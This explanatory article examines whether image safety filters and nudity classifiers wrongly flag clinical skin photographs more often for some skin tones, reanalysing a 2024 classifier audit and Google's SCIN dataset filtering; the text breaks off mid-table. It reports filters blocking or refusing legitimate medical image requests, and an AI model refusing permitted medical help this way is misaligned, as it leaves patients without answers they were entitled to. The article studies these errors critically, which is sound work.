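# Do image safety filters wrongly flag medical skin photographs more often for some skin tones?

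## How image safety filters work and how skin tone is recorded

An image safety filter is any automatic check that blocks or flags a picture because of its content. Chat services, social networks and photo hosts use these filters to keep out pornography, images of child abuse and gore. One common type is the nudity classifier, or NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to contain nudity or sexual content. Another is the graphic-content filter, a model or rule that flags blood, wounds or disturbing images of the body. Clinical photographs, which patients and doctors take of a skin condition with an ordinary camera, can resemble both pornography and gore. *Special Challenges of Sensitive Images*, a white paper on medical imaging, gives the example of a 62-year-old man with gangrene of the genitals, whose wound photographs are tagged for both nudity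 and gruesome content.

Suppose a patient uploads a photograph of a rash on her buttock or breast to a chat model, asks whether it needs treatment, and gets a content warning instead of an answer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes how this can happen in ChatGPT. Automated tools check prompts, uploads and the model's answers, and when they detect a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response.

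The patient's request was legitimate, so the warning was an error. Nobody has established whether such errors happen more often with some skin tones, lesions or parts of the body. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run image safety filters on clinical skin photographs and reported the flags by skin tone. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested filters on other kinds of photographs, or counted how often a chat model failed to answer, without knowing why.

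Jonathan_Meister posted *Flagging Issues Impacting Our Operations* on Google's developer forum on behalf of a start-up that used the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models to detect skin diseases. The post reported that Google's service had begun to block most of the company's pictures, letting fewer than 10% through, even with every safety setting turned off. The company's data policy prevented it from sharing a sample, and the post does not mention skin tone. This account suggests only that wrongful blocking can be severe for one customer.

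### Where an image can stop

A photograph can fail at four points between the patient and the answer. The first is the upload check, where the service rejects the file before the model responds to it. The reason may be purely technical. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a reference page for programmers, lists both `image_too_large` and `image_content_policy_violation` as error codes.

A provider filter is a separate check, run by the company that serves a model, that can block an image or an answer regardless of the model's own response. Microsoft applies one by default to the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service. For models that accept images, the filter rates prompts and answers as safe, low, medium or high for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything rated medium or high. Most photographs of rashes should pass under Microsoft's definitions, which rate non-sexual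 nudity, wounds, scars and surgical treatment as safe and reserve the high rating for content such as explicit depictions of sexual organs and graphic injuries. The filter may not always follow these definitions. *Azure OpenAI False Positive Content Filter Issue When Parsing PDFs with Images* (Hungry Scripter, 2025) reports an error in which a document page with a family photo was rated high for sexual content and safe in every other category.

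A model can be served by a company other than the one that made it. Google hosts Anthropic's Claude models, and Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that screens images in requests for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. If a parent sent Claude a photograph of nappy rash through Google's platform, both companies would check it.

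If the picture passes, the model may still decline the request in its answer, which is called a model refusal. Finally, an output check can stop the answer, sometimes after the first words have appeared.

Developers can tell these events apart only as far as the provider's codes distinguish them. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* and Google's *Safety and content filters* document the current codes, as does Google's *Safety settings* for a newer Gemini interface.

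| Service | Image or prompt stopped | Model declines | Answer stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | error `image_content_policy_violation` | item of type `refusal` | incomplete, reason `content_filter` |
| Anthropic | HTTP 400 error if the input fails validation | ordinary text, no code | stop reason `refusal`, with a category |
| Google, Gemini on Google Cloud | `blockReason` | no code listed | `finishReason`, for example `SAFETY` |
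| Google, newer Gemini API | error `safety` or `prohibited_content` | no code listed | error `safety` |
| Microsoft, Azure | HTTP 400 error, `content_filter` | no code listed | finish reason `content_filter` |

The "refusal" code means that the model itself refused at OpenAI, but that a classifier stopped the response at Anthropic, where the model's own refusals look like any other text. A researcher who counted refusals by code at both companies would therefore be combining different events. Anthropic also returns classifier stops as successful responses, so a developer who watches only the error rate will miss them. Google's newer interface uses the same code, `safety`, whether the filter flagged the patient's picture or the model's reply.

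Even a clear code may not show why a prompt was blocked. The start-up with the skin photographs saw the label "other", which Google defines only as all remaining reasons for blocking a prompt. Turning off the settings would not have removed every filter, because Google keeps its child-safety protections on for everyone. The patient sees only the message the app displays, not the code.

Without codes, people resort to comparing models. In the forum thread *Constant False Positives*, a customer reported that three OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation rejected harmless images in the same way, which suggests a shared filter in front of them. In *2.5 Flash Model blocking images based on content being prohibited*, DrewB reported that photographs of receipts with a hand or finger in view passed under Gemini 2.0 but failed under 2.5. The newer model itself may not be the cause, because Google ties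 the version of its adjustable filters to the version of the model, so changing the model can change the filter too. The support representative who replied on the forum could not reproduce the fault.

### Four ways to build a filter

The oldest method tests each pixel against a colour rule for skin and flags the image if too large a share of its pixels pass. Groh, Harris and colleagues published one such rule in 2021 in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, though they used it to find skin and measure its tone. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel's red value must exceed 95, its green value 40 and its blue value 20. Red must also be the largest of the three and exceed green by more than 15. The rule sets some further limits on the balance of colours.

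Suppose a pixel from lightly pigmented skin has red, green and blue values of 220, 170 and 140. It passes every test in this rule. An invented pixel from dark brown skin in shade, with values of 80, 50 and 40, fails because its red value is below 95. A filter built on this rule would overlook some dark skin and so, other things being equal, would flag dark-skinned patients less often. This follows from arithmetic, not measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that filters always wrongly flag darker skin more often. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) list lighting, differences in skin colour and preset skin ratios among the method's weaknesses in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*.

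A clinical close-up is close to the worst possible input for a filter that judges pictures by their share of skin. Skin might fill a third of the frame in a pornographic picture of a whole person in a room, but it fills nearly all of a close-up of a rash on a forearm. No cut-off can flag the first picture and allow the second, because the harmless picture has the larger share of skin. More careful measures have the same problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) computes skin exposure in AI-generated pictures by dividing the area of body skin by the combined area of body skin, face, clothing and hair. If only body skin is in view, the result is 1, the maximum.

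Engineers tried to improve skin counting by adding other clues. Sutton's *Improving Nudity Detection and NSFW Image Recognition* describes a version at the software company Algorithmia that found a face, read its skin tone and searched for large areas of the same tone elsewhere. It was about 60% accurate and could detect nudity only when a face was present, and close-ups of rashes rarely include one. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) reports a better colour rule, which found 94.9% of skin pixels and wrongly classed 7.2% of other pixels as skin. But recognising skin more accurately does not help a filter tell medical photographs from nudity, since both show real skin.

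Trained image networks replaced pixel counting as the standard method. Developers show a network many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The Freepik classifier in *Bias at the End of the Score* is a current example, trained on 100,000 images to sort pictures into neutral, low, medium and high. Skin tone can affect the result through the choice of training pictures and labels, even though nobody writes a rule about skin colour into the network. If one group appears mostly in pornography and seldom in ordinary scenes, the network may learn to associate that group with pornography. The direction of any error therefore depends on the data, and an outsider has to measure it.

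Another method compares the picture with words. A model such as CLIP turns images and captions into embeddings, long lists of numbers, arranged so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. According to *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (2024), the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion compares the picture's embedding with those of preset unsafe concepts. It computes their cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the two directions align. A related detector uses a yes-or-no classifier trained on the embeddings, and it confuses bikini pictures with nudity. Of the three classifiers in a 2024 audit on everyday photographs, two relied on CLIP embeddings and one on a conventional network. A list of unsafe concepts has no entry for "rash on a buttock", so whether the checker flags such a picture depends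 on how close the picture's embedding is to those of the listed concepts.

The newest filters use a vision-language model, which judges a picture against a written policy. A policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) prohibits images of genitalia, the anus and female nipples, except after mastectomy, during breastfeeding or in medical and educational contexts. The medical exception should protect a patient who photographs a rash on her breast, if the model recognises a medical context in a phone picture with no clinic, ruler or caption in it. The policy's examples of acceptable medical images are anatomical charts and diagrams. A policy can also lead a filter to flag patients' photographs because of the condition they show. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a category that counts severe dermatological conditions as disturbing content.

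A filter of this type can partly explain its flags. *SafeVision* (2025) includes a prompt template that requires a one-sentence description of the image, a one-sentence reason for any flag, and the category. A reviewer could then see whether the model mistook a rash for a wound or missed that the picture was medical. The stated reason may not be the true cause of the flag, but it gives a reviewer more information than a number alone.

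Outsiders often don't know which of these methods a company uses. Riccio and colleagues point out that platforms keep their moderation models private, so independent researchers have to test public ones as stand-ins.

### Scores, thresholds and wrongful flags

Most filters give an image a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. In OpenAI's *Moderation*, each category has a score from 0 to 1 that represents the model's confidence that the input belongs in that category. For instance, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that the filter flags.

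In an invented example, a filter is tested on 1,000 pornographic images and 1,000 clinical photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 950 of the pornographic images and wrongly flags 120 of the clinical photographs, a false positive rate of 12%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the wrongly flagged clinical photographs to 30, or 3%, but increases the number of missed pornographic images from 50 to 150. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without making the filter better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

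Now suppose that 800 of the clinical photographs show lighter skin and 200 show darker skin, and that 16 of the 30 wrongful flags are on lighter skin and 14 are on darker skin. The filter then wrongly flags 2% of the lighter-skin photographs and 7% of the darker-skin ones, even though it applies the same threshold to all of them. The overall rate of 3% hides this gap, which can be found by reporting error rates for each group separately, a method called disaggregated evaluation.

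In 2024, Riccio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real classifiers, using nude art instead of medical photographs. They tested the classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored, and counted every flag as a false positive.

| Classifier | Pornography flagged | Censored art flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NudeNet | 95.8% | 34.7% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 94.7% | 47.9% |
| Private Detector | 72.2% | 21.5% |

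Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, wrongly flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, and the researchers concluded that it was more permissive. A low false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of missed pornography. Different thresholds do not explain every difference between the filters, since the other two rows show that OpenNSFW2 wrongly flagged more art than NudeNet and also missed more pornography.

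Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. A fairness result therefore applies only to the filter version and threshold tested.

### Three measures of skin tone

Comparing error rates by skin tone requires labelling each photograph, usually with one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. *CAMEO* (2026) defines type I skin as very pale skin that always burns and does not tan, and type VI as dark brown or black skin that does not burn. The scale is based on how skin reacts to sunlight, which a photograph does not show, so raters guess the type from visible colour. Groh and colleagues add that the scale does not capture the full diversity of skin.

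Annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI assigned skin types to 312 images that a dermatologist had already labelled. Depending on the type, they matched the dermatologist exactly on 25% to 59% of the images and came within one step on 71% to 85%. *Representation of Psoriasis on the Web for Patients With Skin of Color* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between raters (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), but this measures only how well raters agree with one another, and two people can make the same mistake. Chang and Lipner, in *Analysis of Skin Color on the American Academy of Dermatology Public Education*, list subjectivity and varying light as limits of their own labels. For a filter study, it is safer to report rates for broad groups such as I–II, III–IV and V–VI than for each of the six types, though there will still be errors at the borders between groups.

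The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten steps and describes visible colour rather than sunburn, so it suits photographs better than the Fitzpatrick scale. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* sorted images of 214 dermatology patients on both scales. A Monk label still depends on the rater's judgement and the light in the room. Raters in different countries are used to different ranges of skin colour, so they may assign the same skin to neighbouring steps. A study that uses the scale should report where its raters live and have all of them rate some of the same pictures.

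The individual typology angle takes the rater out. Software converts the pixels to a colour space in which L stands for lightness and b for yellowness, and computes

`ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π`

A higher angle means lighter skin. With L at 65 and b at 18, the angle is about 40 degrees. If the same arm is in dimmer light and L falls to 57, the angle drops to about 21 degrees, though the skin has not changed. Researchers also use different cut-offs to convert angles into Fitzpatrick types, which adds uncertainty. Groh and colleagues give two sets. The dimmer light moves the arm from type III to type IV under one set, and from type II to type III under the other. Even with their best settings, the type estimated from the angle differed from the human label by more than one type in about a third of the images. Some of that disagreement must come from the human labels, because the annotators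 often differed from the dermatologist.

A rash also makes skin tone harder to record, because it changes the colour that the angle measures. The change varies with skin tone, and *CAMEO* notes that redness on types V and VI often appears purple, brown or grey. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* excluded some images because the skin at the sites it needed to measure was red and diseased. A test of filters on photographs of rashes cannot exclude images for that reason, so it would have to measure healthy skin beside the lesion, and a tight close-up may show very little of it.

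## An audit of three nudity classifiers on everyday photographs

The best available measurement of skin-tone differences in nudity classifiers uses pictures of people eating, playing sport and posing for the camera. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on about 23,000 such photographs and compared how often each wrongly flagged people of different skin tones, genders and ages. All three wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, probably in part because the lighter-skin pictures include a larger share of women. Nobody has tested whether the same difference appears in photographs of rashes.

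### The classifiers, the photographs and the labels

NSFW-CNN is a conventional image network that gives each picture separate scores for pornography, "sexy" content, hentai (sexual cartoons), other drawings and neutral content. Leu and colleagues counted a picture as flagged when its pornography score exceeded 0.7, so a high "sexy" score alone was not enough.

CLIP-classifier converts the picture into a CLIP embedding, which a small network turns into a single score with the same cut-off of 0.7. LAION released the classifier alongside LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images, so that users could filter the collection themselves.

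CLIP-distance is the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, including its list of unsafe concepts. Leu and colleagues count 17 concepts, all undisclosed. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) count 20 in Stable Diffusion's filter and give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples. All three classifiers predate 2025, and a medical chat service may use none of them.

The photographs came from two collections that researchers use to train vision models. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) holds about 3 million captioned pictures from the web, and MSCOCO holds about 200,000 pictures of everyday scenes. Leu and colleagues treated every picture as harmless, so they counted every flag as an error. This is a fair assumption for most of the pictures, since Google had filtered pornography out of GCC, but they describe some of the flagged images as having a more sexually explicit tone. As a control,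 they used 11,685 pictures without people from a third collection, PASS.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) had already labelled the people in part of GCC, and *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) had done the same for part of MSCOCO. Three online workers chose a gender and a Fitzpatrick type for each person. The six types were hard to apply, and in GCC's training pictures all three workers chose the same type for only 27% of people. After Garcia and colleagues merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", all three agreed on 80%. Leu and colleagues used these two groups.

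In MSCOCO, 8.1% of the people are in the darker group, but only 3.6% are type V or VI. More than half of the group is therefore type IV or of disputed type, so the audit can't show how the classifiers treat the darkest skin.

### More flags on lighter skin

GCC supplied 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1,048 of darker-skinned people, and MSCOCO supplied 10,635 and 1,358. Leu and colleagues published percentages without margins of error, but multiplying each percentage by the number of pictures gives the number of flags. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one when errors are rare.

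| Photographs | Classifier | Lighter skin flagged | Darker skin flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCC | NSFW-CNN | 63, or 0.73% (0.57–0.94) | 1, or 0.10% (0.02–0.54) |
| GCC | CLIP-classifier | 719, or 8.35% (7.79–8.96) | 20, or 1.91% (1.24–2.93) |
| GCC | CLIP-distance | 447, or 5.19% (4.74–5.68) | 17, or 1.62% (1.02–2.58) |
| MSCOCO | NSFW-CNN | 52, or 0.49% (0.37–0.64) | 3, or 0.22% (0.08–0.65) |
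| MSCOCO | CLIP-classifier | 250, or 2.35% (2.08–2.66) | 16, or 1.18% (0.73–1.91) |
| MSCOCO | CLIP-distance | 169, or 1.59% (1.37–1.84) | 10, or 0.74% (0.40–1.35) |

The gap is clearest for the two CLIP-based classifiers on GCC, where the intervals are far apart. The evidence from NSFW-CNN is much weaker. It made one mistake on darker skin in GCC, so two more would have tripled its error rate. On MSCOCO it made three, compared with about six expected if error rates were equal across skin tones, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

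The six results in the same direction are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the three classifiers judged the same pictures and two of them start from the same kind of CLIP embedding. A quirk of the photographs or of CLIP would therefore affect several of the results.

The audit also did not measure how much pornography each classifier missed, partly because of the ethics of collecting it. The classifiers may therefore have raised fewer false alarms on darker skin because they recognise nudity less well there, in which case they would also let more real pornography through. A patient whose photograph passes benefits either way, but a classifier with this weakness would need a different fix from one without it.

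The audit misprints NSFW-CNN's error rate on pictures without people. The network flagged 10 of the 11,685 pictures, or 0.086%, but the audit prints a rate of 0.397% and an average score of 0.086. The two numbers appear to be swapped, but that may not fully explain the mistake, because an average score of 0.397 would be odd for a network that averaged about 0.03 on pictures of people. The mistake affects the audit's conclusion that the network's error rate on MSCOCO was similar to its rate on pictures without people. Going by the counts, the MSCOCO rate was about five times as high.

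The effect of people is strongest for CLIP-classifier, which flagged only one control picture but 834 of the 11,106 GCC pictures in the gender comparison.

### How much of the gap gender can explain

All three classifiers flagged women more often than men.

| Photographs | Classifier | Women flagged | Men flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCC | NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% |
| GCC | CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% |
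| GCC | CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% |
| MSCOCO | NSFW-CNN | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| MSCOCO | CLIP-classifier | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| MSCOCO | CLIP-distance | 1.25% | 1.24% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men. If the lighter-skin pictures contain more women, a classifier that ignores skin tone completely would still flag them more often. To find out how large the imbalance would have to be, assume that the rates for women and men are the same at every skin tone. With w as the share of women in a group,

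`flag rate = w × 18.53% + (1 − w) × 0.66%`

and therefore

`w = (flag rate − 0.66) / (18.53 − 0.66)`

For lighter skin, the flag rate of 8.35% gives w = 7.69 / 17.87, or 43%. For darker skin, 1.91% gives 1.25 / 17.87, or 7%. Gender could explain the whole gap only if women made up about 43% of the lighter-skin pictures and 7% of the darker-skin ones. (The audit's totals are slightly inconsistent here, since the gender rates imply about 795 flags and the reported total is 834. Assigning all the missing flags to women would lower the 43% to about 41% and barely change the 7%.)

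The actual imbalance in GCC seems to have been smaller. Garcia and colleagues published gender by ethnicity, but not by skin tone. Their workers labelled 3,664 people as Black, of whom 823 (22%) were women. Of the 22,098 people labelled White, 13,651 were men, so at most 38% were women. If women made up 22% of people with darker skin and 38% of those with lighter skin, the formula predicts flag rates of about 4.7% and 7.5%. That is a gap of 2.8 percentage points, compared with an observed gap of 6.4. By this rough estimate, gender accounts for a little under half of the difference. The estimate substitutes ethnicity for skin tone and counts people instead of pictures, so the true share could be quite different.

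MSCOCO allows a more direct check because Zhao and colleagues did report gender within each skin-tone group. After excluding pictures with mixed or unclear gender, about 33% of the lighter-skin pictures and 24% of the darker-skin ones show women. Using this collection's rates for women and men, the same formula predicts that CLIP-classifier would flag 2.2% of the lighter-skin pictures and 1.8% of the darker-skin ones. It actually flagged 2.4% and 1.2%. Gender predicts only about a third of that gap, but the predicted 1.8% is within the confidence interval for darker skin, so chance could have produced the rest.

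CLIP-distance gives the strongest evidence that gender isn't the only factor. On GCC it flagged 4.1% of pictures of men and 5.5% of pictures of women, so under the same assumption the rate for any mixture of men and women should fall between the two. It flagged 1.6% of the darker-skin pictures. Even if all of those pictures had shown only men, it should have flagged about 43 of them, but it flagged 17. The main weakness in this argument is that the gender and skin-tone comparisons don't use exactly the same pictures. A photograph of a man and a woman with the same skin tone counts only in the skin-tone comparison, and the classifier may flag such pictures unusually rarely.

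A table of flags by gender and skin tone together would avoid most of this guesswork. Leu and colleagues had both labels for many of the pictures but reported the flags only by each label separately.

### Differences between the pictures themselves

A gap that remains after accounting for gender would still not prove that the classifiers react to skin colour, because the photographs differ in other ways too. Zhao and colleagues found that lighter-skinned people in MSCOCO appear more often indoors and with furniture, and darker-skinned people more often outdoors and with vehicles. In GCC, lighter-skinned people also take up more of the frame on average. If the classifiers flag close-up portraits more often, they would flag lighter-skinned people more because of the framing.

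Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined this kind of problem for gender in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), using the labelled pictures from both collections, among others. They shrank each GCC picture to 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves little more than rough patches of colour, and trained a network to predict the person's gender. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based only on a list of the objects in the picture were right 81% of the time.

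These details affected the bias scores of the models they tested. In the MSCOCO pictures, slightly blurring the background changed one vision-language model's gender bias score by 166%. The scores came from questions about personality and jobs, so the size of the effect doesn't transfer to nudity filters. But the same problem applies to any comparison of skin tones in pictures from the web, and the audit did not match its pictures for setting, clothing or distance from the camera.

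### Children, faces and food

The age comparison covers only GCC, because MSCOCO has no age labels.

| Classifier | Child (0–14) | Young (15–29) | Adult (30–64) | Senior (65 and over) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

The audit's text contradicts the table. According to the text, children had the highest rate under NSFW-CNN and CLIP-classifier, and young people had the highest under CLIP-distance. In the table, children have the highest rate under NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance, and CLIP-classifier flagged young people about ten times as often as children. The two CLIP-based classifiers may be swapped in the text. The audit's conclusion adds that children ranked second under the remaining classifier, but in the table they rank third, behind young people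 and adults. The zeros for seniors are based on only 223 pictures and are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%.

Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies. This is relevant to parents who photograph nappy rash, but the audit does not report a separate rate for such pictures.

Leu and colleagues also looked at which parts of a picture led to a flag. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals to colour the regions that contributed most to the result. For the CLIP-based classifiers they used RISE, which hides random parts of the picture many times and records how the score changes.

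Women's faces were important regions for all three classifiers, most strongly for CLIP-classifier. In one picture of a woman beside a man who showed much more skin, the important region was around the woman's face. NSFW-CNN often flagged hands and people eating. The auditors suspect that exposed skin plays a substantial part in both cases, but they could not establish why. CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, even in pictures without people, presumably because their shapes resemble something on its list of concepts. These are selected examples, so they suggest which cues matter but do not measure how often each one caused an error.

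### Why clinical photographs may behave differently

These cues make it risky to predict from the audit which patients a filter would wrongly flag. Neither collection was built around skin disease, and close-ups of bare skin are presumably rare in both. The labelled part of GCC includes only pictures in which software detected a person in a box of more than 5,000 pixels. This would often exclude a photograph of a rash that fills the frame, with no head or limbs in view.

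A photograph of eczema on a woman's forearm doesn't show her face, so CLIP-classifier's large difference between women and men might shrink or disappear in such pictures, along with the part of the skin-tone gap that depends on it. The photograph also contains far more bare skin than a typical family photograph, and it is unknown whether the classifier would treat it like a picture without people or like a nude. A photograph of acne on a young woman's cheeks is closer to the pictures in the audit, where the same classifier flagged 12% of young people. If the audit's pattern holds anywhere in dermatology, it is most likely to hold in pictures of the face.

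The lesion itself could also change the result. In *False positives*, a discussion page for a different nudity classifier by Falcons.ai, Dolfik reported that pictures with red tones were prone to wrongful flags, and Falcons.ai replied that flesh tones trigger them too. Since inflammation often looks less red on dark skin, a classifier that overreacts to red might flag photographs of rashes on lighter skin more often, for a reason unrelated to gender or faces. This is speculation from a handful of forum examples, but comparing photographs of inflamed and healthy skin from the same patients could test it.

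The gap could also reverse. A network may have been trained on fewer close-ups of dark skin and classify them more erratically. The audit cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Training data as a possible cause

The pornography used to train classifiers is an obvious possible cause, since it may mostly show light-skinned women. Leu and colleagues do not test this hypothesis, and little is known about the pictures used to train these classifiers. NSFW-CNN was trained on an unstated number of images gathered by a scraping tool. CLIP-classifier was trained on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, and its makers did not explain how they chose them.

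A mostly white collection of pornography could cause the gap only if the harmless pictures in the same training set showed lighter skin less often. If 90% of the pornography and 70% of the harmless pictures showed lighter skin, darker skin would be three times as common among the harmless pictures, and the network could lower its score for pictures of darker skin. If both shares were 90%, skin tone would carry no information about the label.

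The little evidence available does not settle which situation is more realistic. Eden (2018), in *Nudity detection in AI*, examined a small test set that a company had used to compare commercial nudity filters. It had 90 nude pictures, all of women, and Eden counted 15 (17%) that featured non-white women. That is close to the share of people in GCC whom Garcia and colleagues labelled as darker-skinned, about 16%. The definitions differ, and none of the three audited classifiers is known to have been trained on Eden's pictures. Still, the comparison shows that a set of nude pictures can feature mostly white people without being much whiter than ordinary pictures from the web.

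However, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. A classifier trained on such material might flag some groups of darker-skinned women more often, and a single darker-skin category would hide this.

The hypothesis also fits CLIP-distance poorly. That classifier has no pornographic training set of its own, yet it showed one of the clearest gaps. Any effect of training data would have to come from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A direct test would be to train the same network several times, varying only the skin tones in the pornographic and harmless training pictures, and see whether the gap changes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for nudity classifiers.

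### Other tests, and audits since 2025

An earlier test agrees with the audit's direction but is too small to support it. Garcia and colleagues used 4,614 GCC captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion, and its safety checker flagged 36 of the generated pictures. The published percentages correspond to 31 pictures. One of these came from the caption of a photograph showing darker skin, compared with about two expected. The skin-tone labels came from the original photographs, and the people in the generated pictures may have looked quite different.

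No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the skin-tone comparison on real photographs. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested four moderation services for fairness across several groups, including ethnicity, but only on text. The image studies concentrate on gender, and several agree with Leu and colleagues. Doh and colleagues tested 26,400 AI-generated pictures with an NSFW detector from the developer of the audit's NSFW-CNN, and it flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusting generated pictures to score higher on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer, raised the share classed as NSFW by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

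Generated pictures make it hard to separate the detector's bias from the generator's. Doh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion gave women more exposed necks, shoulders and cleavage regardless of the prompt, so some of the flags on images of women may have been correct by the detector's standard.

The closest follow-up to the 2024 audit, *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026), used the same labelled GCC photographs to compare older classifiers that measure similarity with vision-language models that give a written reason for each decision. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women, and the models that gave reasons were not consistently fairer. In the 2024 audit, by contrast, all three classifiers flagged women more. If gender produced part of the skin-tone gap, a filter that is stricter with men could narrow or even reverse that gap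 on the same photographs.

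## A pornography filter used in building Google's skin photograph collection

In 2023, Google researchers ran a pornography filter on thousands of photographs that people had sent in of their own skin problems. These photographs are much closer to what a patient would upload to a chat model than the everyday pictures in the 2024 audit. The researchers used the filter to clean the collection for release, and they did not report whether it removed some skin tones more often than others. The released photographs have already passed one filter, which affects any later research that uses them to test another.

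### How Google collected and filtered the photographs

Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the collection, called SCIN (Skin Condition Image Network), in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*. They drew up about 3,000 search terms from a list of 100 conditions and, from March 2023, showed advertisements to US adults who searched for those terms on a mobile device. About 90,000 people clicked, and 5,749 consented and sent one to three photographs. The researchers asked for a close-up, a picture from an angle and one showing the whole affected body part. Contributors could also answer questions about themselves and their condition.

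Some of these pictures were bound to be difficult for a nudity classifier. The listed conditions included genital herpes and tinea cruris, a fungal infection of the groin, and the body part options included "Genitalia / Groin" and "Buttocks". A contributor with a groin rash who followed the instructions would have sent at least one picture of the entire groin.

Contractors first covered faces, tattoos and anything else that could identify a person. Ward and colleagues then removed material in five steps:

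1. spam and pictures without a skin condition, which the contractors had marked by hand
2. duplicates, which software found by comparing image features
3. pictures that might show children, according to a "child presence" score
4. pictures that might be pornographic, according to a combination of a "pornographic" score and a "medical image" score
5. pictures in which no skin condition was visible after the redaction, which people checked by hand.

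Only after this did dermatologists suggest diagnoses and estimate skin types from the pictures.

It is unclear which tool produced the child presence score. The paper cites *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022), but that post does not mention such a score. It describes software that finds abuse images and is designed to ignore innocent ones, such as a child playing in the bath, whereas SCIN needed to exclude any picture of a child. Since the contractors had already covered the faces, the software probably had to judge age from a torso or a limb, which seems likely to produce mistakes.

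### How a medical score can rescue a picture

The reference given for the pornography step is Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, the manual for a commercial service that rates pictures in five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. SCIN's "pornographic" score presumably corresponds to the adult category. A neural network gives each category a score from 0 to 1, which the service converts into one of five ratings from "very unlikely" to "very likely" (Robinson, 2016, *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API*).

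Ward and colleagues do not publish their thresholds or the rule they used to combine the two scores. One simple possibility is to remove a picture if its adult score is at least 0.7 and its medical score is below 0.5. The table applies this rule to four invented pictures.

| Invented picture | Adult score | Medical score | Using the adult score alone | Using both scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
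| Nude selfie | 0.95 | 0.05 | removed | removed |
| Close-up of genital warts | 0.90 | 0.80 | removed | kept |
| Faint rash on a buttock | 0.80 | 0.20 | removed | removed |
| Rash on a forearm | 0.10 | 0.20 | kept | kept |

The medical score lets the photograph of the warts through, but not the one of the faint rash. The real filter may have had the same weakness. According to Robinson, the medical category mainly detected open wounds, genital close-ups and severe symptoms of disease. Google offered it as a category of inappropriate content, so that customers could screen out shocking medical pictures. Ward and colleagues instead used it to let medical pictures through. A filter that relies on it would be more likely to let through photographs of severe disease than of mild disease, and many of SCIN's contributors had mild or recent problems. Of those who reported how long they had had the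 condition, 54% said less than a week.

Robinson's description was seven years old when SCIN began, and Google may have retrained the model since. Google Cloud now defines the medical rating more broadly, as the likelihood that a picture is medical. Robinson also reports that Google had trained the adult classifier not to flag nudity in a medical context. Ward and colleagues still added a medical score, which suggests that they did not want to depend on that training alone.

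A rescue score could also create a difference between skin tones even if the adult score did not. If the medical score responds to redness, the filter may rescue pictures of inflamed dark skin less often, because they look less red. Nobody appears to have tested this. The effect would run opposite to the gap in the 2024 audit, so the direction of any overall difference is hard to guess.

### What the 331 safety removals include

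The published counts add up exactly.

| Step | Submissions removed | Submissions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received | – | 5,749 |
| Spam or no skin condition | 118 | 5,631 |
| Duplicates | 267 | 5,364 |
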